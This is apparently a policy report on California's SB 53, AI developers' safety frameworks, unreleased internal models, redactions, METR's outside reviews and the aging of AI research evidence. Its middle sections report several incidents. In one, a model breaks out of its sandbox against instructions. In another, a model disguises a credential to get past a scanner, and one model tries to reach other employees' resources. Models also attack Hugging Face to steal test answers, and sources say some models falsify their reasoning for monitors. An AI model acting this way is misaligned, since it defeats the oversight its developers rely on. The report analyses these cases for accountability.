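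Bonta sued on 16 November. The suit alleges public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state is seeking court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

Neither claim directly seeks the much larger penalties in SB 53. But the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so a breach of another statute can support a claim under it. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies. He alleges that the company kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models, and that it answered his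 subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, had published technical and independent reports, and would keep working with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the suit, and there has been no public finding on either of the Midas Project's allegations.

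### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic openly changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The policy had consisted of promises that if a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic would put a certain safeguard in place or pause. Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause if Anthropic could not meet the safety thresholds.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said one reason for changing it was that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced Anthropic into a very costly slowdown while competitors kept building, and Anthropic itself decided whether a model had crossed it. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make commitments alone while competitors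 were "blazing ahead". The company now relies more on publishing regular risk reports.

Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect, to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. She is a critic, and her newsletter belongs to the group that brought the complaints against OpenAI, but the existence of the two documents is not in dispute. If only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, Anthropic did not have to justify dropping its pledge to pause, within 30 days or at all, and California cannot penalise it for departing from the more detailed policy.

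A court might see this differently. The Act defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk. Anthropic's policy seems to fit that description whatever the company calls it, as does OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But the Act requires each developer to publish "a" framework, which may let a company choose which document binds it. Until this is settled, readers can't assume that a promise is enforceable without checking whether the developer offered the framework containing it for legal compliance.

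### xAI's limit on lying

xAI published the fuller version of its framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline it had accepted at the AI summit in Seoul. It included an unusually clear rule: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

xAI explained that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. The company would have a point if the benchmark tested situations that a coding tool rarely meets. Gallagher argues that loss of control is, if anything, a bigger concern with models that act on their own. A coding agent that falsely reports passing tests can do real damage, and its user may not discover the problem until the software is running. xAI could have written an exception for coding models into the framework when it set the limit, only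 a week before the release.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a reported 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but she places it just under the limit, so she presumably means the share of lies. A single point below the line says little about whether the model is safe, since a limit on one benchmark also gives a developer an incentive to train for that benchmark. Still, the number did something that the vaguer language in other frameworks could not. Anyone could compare the score with the rule and see the conflict, without access to xAI's staff or data. The episode came before SB 53 was in force, so xAI faced no state penalty for it.

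### OpenAI's rewrite since August 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in its model Astra. It paused internal work on the model until it could meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, with much of that work still paused, the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had set earlier. Much of the framework's text dated from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

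OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its framework by late November. It classified Astra as Critical and released it in September while still revising the rules, so Astra's card is best read against version 2. That version had some effect, since it requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model and OpenAI stopped work on Astra before release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company also halted its largest planned training run of that type, though OpenAI attributed its wider changes to both Astra and the Hugging Face attack.

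### New evidence, competition and a fixed standard

New evidence is a good reason to revise a framework. OpenAI's first version predates any model that could have attacked Hugging Face, and the company says it still lacks a reliable test for long-range autonomy. Keeping the old text for the sake of consistency would preserve its mistakes. According to Gallagher, Dean Ball thinks that not prescribing the content of frameworks may be a strength of SB 53, because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards.

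Competition is a weaker reason to relax safeguards. If a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI's model does not become any safer. OpenAI could reasonably argue that its restraint would prevent less harm, because an attacker could use the rival's model instead. But every developer could make that argument, and if they all did, safeguards would fall to the level of the least careful company. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns. Kaplan's explanation of version 3.0 largely fits that prediction, though Karnofsky's concern about distorted judgements would apply even without competitors.

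Either kind of revision disadvantages outsiders, because a developer that changes its rules during testing can choose the version its model passes. In most of the cases above, though, the developer did not change the text. OpenAI and xAI argued that an existing rule did not cover their model, and OpenAI later left out tiers that it had promised. Freezing the frameworks would not have prevented any of this. An outside body would have had to decide what the rule meant before the model went on sale, and Gallagher points out that no such body exists.

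She compares frameworks to company accounts. In the United States, an independent board overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission writes the accounting standards, so a company does not write the rules for its own audit. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed that, for AI, the government set the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop the technical methods. Gallagher thinks audits alone would achieve little, because an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its thin compliance framework. Ball's warning about slow rule-makers would apply to such bodies too, though less than to a legislature.

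California could make a smaller change, without creating a new institution, by letting a developer apply stricter rules in its safety framework at once but looser ones only to models whose testing starts after the new text is public. Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge to pause, but the pledge would still have applied to any model it was already testing.

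## Models used only inside the company and information kept from the public

Developers apply their safety frameworks to some models that customers never see. Staff may use a new model for months to write code, analyse data and run experiments, and the company may never sell it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed one such model, Model 2. Employees were using it "heavily" alongside Claude Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By early November it was still unreleased, and Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* California's law did not require Anthropic to publish a model report on any of the three.

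### Internal use under SB 53

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report only when it makes a model available to a third party. Employees are not third parties in the ordinary sense, so a company could let its entire staff use a model for a year without publishing a report on it. The Act also makes an exception for sharing a model with contractors who help develop or test it.

Publishing a model's results does not count as deployment. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Companies can therefore advertise what an internal model does well without having to publish a report on its risks. Selling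 a product that runs on the model would count as deployment, because customers would be using the model even if they never learned its name.

The Act does put some duties on large developers before release. Their frameworks must describe how they review risk assessments and safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", how they protect the weights of unreleased models, and how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The Legislature did not define "extensively" or set a minimum level of protection, so the value of the duty depends on how specific each developer's promises are. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of Encode has complained that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, California has little to enforce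 against Anthropic on this subject.

Every three months, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. They may choose another "reasonable" schedule without the Office's consent if they notify it in writing. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* directs them to a confidential online portal, which also accepts reports of safety incidents from developers and the public.

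The Office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The California Legislature justified this restriction and the exemption from public-records requests by finding that the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a fair reason to keep a description of a weakness in a company's monitoring secret, but it does little to justify hiding whether the company filed a summary.

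The Act requires the Office to review incident reports from developers, but not their summaries of internal risk. From January 2027 the Office must publish an annual, anonymised account of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees. Neither account has to cover the summaries, which are also missing from the list of documents that the two offices may forward to the Legislature, the Governor and federal agencies. A company could therefore report a rising risk every quarter, or stop reporting, without the public finding out. An annual count of the summaries received from each company would at least show whether it was still reporting, without revealing anything about its models.

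Developers must report "critical safety incidents" and state whether each was associated with internal use, but many serious failures inside a company would not qualify. Three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

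### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI has voluntarily described some failures of this kind. Its post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) is about an unreleased model that can work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. During limited internal use, staff saw the model do things that OpenAI's existing tests had not covered.

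In one case the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which asked for submissions on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and submitted its work publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method. Six later record entries cited it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7.

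In another case, the model tried to recover solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login credential in its code. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together while the program ran. It told the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner, so the episode might not count as deception under SB 53, although the model did defeat a control.

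OpenAI paused access. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. It then replayed a small set of earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. One missed action was an unjustified attempt to access other employees' computing resources.

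The post describes individual failures candidly but gives readers little basis for judging the decision to resume access. OpenAI does not name the model or say when it paused access, how many people had used the model, how often the model misbehaved or how many sessions the company replayed. It had also restored access several weeks before publishing, so nobody outside the company could have objected in time. Any summary it sent to California might contain the missing figures, but only a few officials could read it.

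### The Hugging Face incident

In the same week, OpenAI revealed that the attack on Hugging Face was the work of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a stronger system that it had not released. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, reports that the models were trying to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

OpenAI had said publicly that it treated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, but it had made no equivalent public statement about the unreleased system. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed that the unreleased system was Critical. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards for internal use were, since OpenAI had argued in February that it needed them only for models with long-range autonomy, and these models had reportedly worked alone for days. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's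 specific questions. It promised a technical report once its review was complete, and later published one.

Readers of the two July disclosures also had trouble telling the models apart. OpenAI wrote in its post that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since it restored access to the long-horizon model. The attack on Hugging Face had taken place earlier that month. Both statements can be true if the attackers were different models, or if OpenAI was counting staff use but not tests. A fixed codename for each internal model would have let readers check whether the same model was involved.

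OpenAI may not have had to file an incident report with California under SB 53. No one is known to have been hurt, and the law's deception category would apply only if the escape amounted to deceiving OpenAI and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI may therefore have voluntarily told the public more than the law would have required it to tell the state.

### Anthropic's risk reports

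Anthropic discusses internal models in two kinds of document. Its system cards sometimes use experience with one model as evidence about another. For example, the card for Opus 4.7 cites mistakes made by Mythos Preview. Its risk reports, published every three to six months, cover the company's models together, including unreleased ones. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

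Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers how the company reviews a model before staff may use it, how it monitors that use and where the monitoring falls short. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also admitted running 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters switched off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Neither disclosure would obviously belong in a system card for a single model.

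Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. This explains why Model 2 had no launch date but not why Anthropic held back a stronger model. Mowshowitz (2026) suggested in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 might be specialised for internal work, or that Anthropic might consider it too dangerous to sell or likely to help competitors. Anthropic's statement does not rule out any of these guesses.

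The risk report also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic published it on 14 August, and it covers events up to 15 July. Model 3 finished training in August or September and Model 4 in September or October, so neither appears in the August report as a finished model. The public learned about both from a report published on 5 November by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. METR used codenames that Anthropic had supplied, and understood that the company uses different ones internally. If Anthropic sells a descendant of Model 2, readers may not be able to connect it with the August risk assessment.

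Leaving out internal models can also distort the public's idea of how fast AI is improving. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that the acceleration is visible only when the internal models are included. A researcher who relied on system cards for released models could therefore reasonably have concluded that progress was not accelerating.

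### What employees told Axios

On 24 November Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. She cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources said the models had become hard to contain in tests, and that some of the most advanced ones hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

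Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models. The spokesperson said Anthropic might slow down or hold models back even at a cost, and had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean…* (2026), OpenAI had said in a post of 18 November that it now holds back models that need more time, including GPT-6.1 Astra, and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. Neither company has announced that it will stop releasing models.

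Other sources support parts of Mills's account. METR confirmed that Anthropic has stronger models than it sells, and OpenAI's own posts describe models that escaped restrictions. The claims about false reasoning are harder to assess, because the sources are anonymous and the article does not identify the models or describe the tests. Given the number of sources, the worry is probably widespread among people close to the work, but that number does not show how often a given model misbehaves.

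Employees have few protected ways to disclose information about internal models. SB 53 forbids developers to punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The term covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may exclude an engineer who just uses the model. The Act does not protect disclosures to journalists. Other whistleblower laws may help, but an employee who wants to warn the public about an internal model has good reason to stay anonymous, which makes the warning harder to check.

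Anthropic's reply is also relevant to the proposal to keep powerful models inside companies. Internal-only use prevents customers from misusing a model, but it doesn't stop the model from sabotaging research or breaking out of a test. It also avoids the release that triggers a public report in California. If companies adopted the proposal and the law stayed the same, the public would have the least documentation on the most capable models.

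### Apollo Research and the European question

Apollo Research raised this problem in April 2025 in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, before Anthropic or OpenAI had disclosed any of the models above. Apollo argued that because developers use their most advanced systems first and have a strong incentive to apply them to AI research, a misaligned model could influence the training of its successors before anyone outside the company knew it existed. Apollo also worried that a company could gain great economic or political power from systems that governments and rivals could not see.

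Apollo recommended that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal use, set rules on who may use a model and for what, and create internal bodies to oversee this. It also recommended that they share selected information with governments and plan jointly for emergencies. SB 53, passed five months later, contains versions of two of these ideas. It requires companies to cover internal use in their frameworks and to share information with the government in confidential summaries. It leaves the rules on access and oversight to the companies.

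The European Union's AI Act may go further, but this is disputed. On the simplest reading, a model that never leaves the company is not on the EU market, so its developer has no duties under the Act. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research.

There are two arguments that the EU AI Act covers some systems used only inside the company. First, the Act separately covers "putting into service" an AI system, which includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU. A developer whose European staff work with an internal coding agent might meet that definition, although its duties would depend on how risky the Act considers the system's purpose. Second, the Act's introductory text exempts internal processes from the duties on models only if they are inessential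 and do not affect people's rights, which could imply that the duties cover essential internal use. That inference is weaker than an express rule, because excluding some uses does not establish that all others are included.

Even if essential uses are covered, the two sides could disagree about which uses are essential. METR found that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that internal models matter a great deal to the company's next products. Anthropic could answer that it would have built those products anyway, only more slowly.

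The European rules apply more clearly to a model that the company later sells. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess risks from development as well as from use, so a company might have to account for what happened while only its staff had the model. This would not cover Model 2 if Anthropic never sells it. The European Commission could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing examples of essential internal use.

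### Redaction and omission

SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it publishes under the Act when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full text for five years, so the Attorney General could ask for it in a later investigation. No agency checks redactions when a document is published.

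Descriptions of how a model helped can be misused, as test questions can. Describing which step of a biological or cyber attack plan the model corrected could guide someone working on the same plan. Details of how a company monitors its own models could help an intruder, or a model that later reads the text, avoid the monitoring.

In its risk reports, Anthropic redacts text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The second ground is broader than the trade-secret ground in California's SB 53, because information can be commercially sensitive without being a trade secret. The difference would matter only if Anthropic published the reports to comply with SB 53, and it presents them as part of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic shows the full reports to its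 technical staff, including a Stress-Testing Team, and to some outside reviewers, whom it asks whether the redactions are appropriate.

A developer can also leave information out without redacting it. SB 53 calls for summaries from large developers, which by nature omit most of the underlying evidence, and it doesn't require developers to disclose what the summaries leave out. A redaction at least shows readers that something is missing. Checking for omissions requires a reviewer who has seen the material left out of the draft.

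### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since 2025, with different levels of access each time.

| Published | Subject | What METR saw |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage risk | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and further private evidence |
| March 2026 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions |
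| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February risk report | A private supplement, including the questions in a staff survey |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August risk report | The internal version of the report only |
| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August risk report | A private version of the report and extensive internal data |
| November 2026 | How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and staff interviews |

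In the first review, METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Opus 4.6, describes such a check in more detail. METR asked what kind of information Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reason was accurate, whether the redaction fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

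Anthropic had redacted five passages. It labelled four as intellectual property. METR agreed about three of them but considered the other only commercially sensitive. Anthropic labelled the fifth passage "public safety", to which METR would have added operational security. METR concluded that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without much improving the public's understanding, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm to itself.

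METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it was less satisfied with the reasoning. It thought the model might recognise when it was being tested and behave better. It also objected that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher. After seeing a draft of METR's review, Anthropic revised its report, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

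METR changed some of its judgements because of information the public did not have. In its report, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. But it told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably did worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

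METR missed a problem with the staff survey in one review and found it in the next. Five of the 16 employees had at first answered that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, or probably would within three months. Anthropic questioned them again and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. In its March 2026 review, METR repeated that all five had changed their answers. When METR examined the survey for its next review, it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to correct the text.

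That review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), criticized the evidence as a whole more harshly. The most reassuring answer employees could give in Anthropic's survey was that meeting the threshold was less than 50% likely, which still allows for a high risk. Anthropic had also told them in the survey that it would use their answers to help rule out the danger. On the published evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because customers had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research.

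Nobody outside Anthropic had used Model 2, so METR's reviewers could not rely on customers' experience and depended much more on what the company showed them. For the August risk report, they had little material at first. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as "relatively lightweight" and based only on the internal version of the report.

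METR had far more access for its November work. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review was a useful second opinion, though it appeared almost four months after that date.

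### What an outside reviewer can and cannot confirm

The other November document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits most clearly. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For example, METR reported that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop AI progress from continuing, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore cannot judge whether they would have reached the same conclusions.

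Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would damage Anthropic commercially and give others "a roadmap" to go faster, worsening the risks that worry METR. The argument is partly convincing, since a method that speeds up Anthropic would probably speed up its rivals. But it could justify hiding almost anything a company knows about making better models, and only people who have read the redacted text can judge whether it applies.

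METR reduced the problem by negotiating the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing text. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the reasoning has a gap, roughly where it is and that it matters, which is more than they learn from most redacted documents.

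A reviewer with this kind of access can confirm that a hidden passage exists, that its label is accurate and that the public text does not misrepresent it. METR found, for instance, that Anthropic's published summaries of its survey and monitoring in the February report were generally consistent with what METR had seen in private, apart from one miscounted answer. A reviewer can also say whether the hidden text would change the conclusion.

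A reviewer cannot check material the company did not share. METR stated in two of its reviews that it had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave certain private information out of its reports. It also did not rerun most of Anthropic's experiments, so an error in the company's data could go unnoticed, as the missing survey answer did at first. METR's findings apply to the models and dates it examined, and a newer model may already be in use by the time they are published.

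The contract also let Anthropic veto publication of the March, May and October 2026 reviews. It did not block any of them, and the only redaction was one rephrased point in the March review. But readers might not learn of a review that a company had blocked, so a series of mostly favourable published reviews is weaker evidence than it looks. METR has said it wants companies to be able to redact reviews but not block them. McCandlish described the November work as separate from Anthropic's later commitment to place outside evaluators inside the company. That commitment may give reviewers better terms.

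Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access to non-public information about their internal use of AI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR had more editorial independence than in earlier work. METR wants periodic outside assessments of internal use throughout the industry. California requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but it does not require them to give any third party access.

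## What readers wrongly conclude from old or partial documents

Readers can misunderstand a developer's report, or rely on it after it is out of date, even if an outside reviewer has confirmed that it is accurate. They may mistake a family name such as "ChatGPT" for a single model, an old score for the limit of what a system can do now, a status label for a safety rating, or a long report for a thorough one. There is good evidence of confusion over names and dates, much of it from researchers' own papers.

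### How old the evidence is when it appears

Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 studies that tested named generative-AI models and appeared between 18 July 2025 and 17 July 2026. He searched for candidates with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, then opened, selected and coded the studies himself. For variety, he chose journal papers and preprints on medical diagnosis, exam marking, tutoring, chip design and other tasks. Nobody else checked his coding. Because he did not draw a random sample or use a fixed set of search terms, his figures describe these 40 studies and are not estimates for the whole field.

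For each study, Iacono counted the days between the release of the newest model it tested and the study's appearance. The median was 281 days, with a range of 11 to 939. The 25 journal articles had a median of 395 days, compared with 56 for the 14 preprints. In three preprints that appeared on 15 July 2026, however, the newest models tested were already 15 to 24 months old. Because Iacono counted only the newest model in each study, his figures understate the age of the evidence where researchers did most of their work on an older one.

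In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the models already had a public successor in the same family. Some of these studies deliberately compared an old model with its successor, so not all 35 were out of date. More worryingly, only three studies clearly reran part of their evaluation on a newer model, and only seven named a model precisely enough to identify the version. The rest used names such as "GPT-4o" or "Copilot", which can cover several snapshots.

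The count of seven may still be too high. Iacono credits a study of ophthalmology exam questions with naming an exact version, "Azure GPT-4o 2024-05-01-preview", and calculates its age from 1 May 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May, so the date probably identifies a version of the Azure interface the researchers used to reach the model. If so, Iacono mistook an interface version for a model version, even while looking for precise names.

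Iacono argues that elapsed time, which he calls "calendar distance", is only one measure of how far a tested system is from the current one. "Generational distance" is the number and size of the releases since the test, and "system distance" covers changes around the model, such as its reasoning settings, search tools, memory and routing. He measured only calendar distance, so his figures may miss studies that were recent in days but out of date in other ways. One preprint on coding tested GPT-5.5 when it was about 80 days old, but OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 four days before the preprint appeared. Another tested Claude Fable 5 about a month after its launch. Anthropic can send requests that trigger Fable 5's safeguards to Opus 4.8, so some answers labelled "Fable 5" may come from Opus 4.8.

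Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, covered far more papers and measured how far the tested models lagged in ability. They used a DeepSeek model to read abstracts, and some full texts, from January 2022 to early April 2026, and identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. They compared the best model in each paper with the most capable one available at the time of testing, using an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Among the 12,668 papers they could compare, the median gap was 10.45 points on the index, about a third more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year.

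The true gap may be smaller. Most papers do not state when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date six months before publication. If researchers tested earlier than that, their models were closer to the frontier than the calculation shows. Among the 746 comparable papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who record dates may choose better models, so that figure could be too low for papers without dates.

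Vague names also affected the result. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that "ChatGPT" without a version meant GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they instead inferred the version from the paper's date, the median gap fell from 10.45 to 9.01. Their finding that 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025 relied on GPT-3.5 or an older model also depends largely on this assumption, because only 174 of the 810 named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3.

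Gringras and Salahshoor point out that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". A school may use a cheap or old model, and a study of that model may be the best evidence the school can get. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to repeat the analysis using the best model available at a moderate price, but did not have the past prices they needed.

### How a dated result becomes a claim about "AI"

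A result becomes misleading when someone turns it into a statement about AI today. In Iacono's example, a sentence reporting that GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024 will remain true, but "Large language models achieve 68%" may not, because the models it refers to keep changing.

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. Two people coded a smaller set of 231 papers by hand and found nearly the same share. The practice has become more common over time. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text could be analysed gave the date of the tests, so even readers of the full paper often cannot tell how old the evidence is. Gringras and Salahshoor found no reliable evidence that papers with negative conclusions tested weaker models than papers with positive ones.

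METR's study of programmers shows how this happens. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The result was about those developers and the AI tools of early 2025.

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but METR (2026) reported in February that it could not get a reliable estimate of AI's effect on developers' speed. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Ten developers from the original study took about 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took about 4% less, but both confidence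 intervals extended to a 9% slowdown. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

Seven weeks later, a post on a software blog, *METR's February 2026 Update* (2026), claimed that the headline finding had not changed and that developers were still 19% slower. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), on another blog, warned about posts that made the opposite mistake and presented the same update as evidence of an 18% productivity boost. Both interpretations left out METR's warning about its data. METR may have contributed to the first mistake by reporting "a speedup of -18%", since a hurried reader could take the minus sign for a slowdown.

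The first post cited the new document but still repeated the old figure of "19% slower", so publishing an update does not reliably correct the record. METR no longer supported using that 2025 figure as a current one, but it had not offered a replacement, and a specific number is easier to repeat than a statement that the effect is unknown.

News coverage can also leave readers with an outdated picture of AI systems. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes a University of Oxford study that found AI often gave wrong health advice. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, pointed out that the people in the study had used only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. By then OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. Axios also misdated the release of Llama 4 to 2024 instead of April 2025.

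Roose's point is a good reason not to treat the study as a measure of how accurate chatbots are now, but it matters less for the study's explanation of the errors. According to Axios, most of them came from how people asked their questions, and people may well ask a newer model in the same way. But a newer model might be better at noticing that a question leaves out something important, so only testing would show whether the errors persist.

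Iacono makes a similar distinction. He expects accuracy scores, rankings and claims about what AI cannot do to date quickly, while findings about trust, learning and working habits may last longer, though he has not tested this proposal. An essay in Times Higher Education is less optimistic about studies of people, arguing that a two-year gap between collecting and publishing data on students' use of AI makes the data obsolete for current decisions on teaching or policy. The disagreement is partly about purpose, since an old survey can still be a good record of what students did at the time.

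Researchers could prevent many of these errors by putting the snapshot, the test date and the settings in the sentence that reports the result, as Iacono recommends. He also suggests that they add a note on newer models when a journal accepts the paper, and retest a few well-chosen cases if an important conclusion is likely to have changed. Rerunning a whole study after every release would cost too much. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist, which journals would enforce and funders would support by paying for API access. Both proposals depend partly on developers, because a researcher who tests ChatGPT through its website cannot report the snapshot if OpenAI does not disclose it.

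### Driver assistance sold as "Autopilot"

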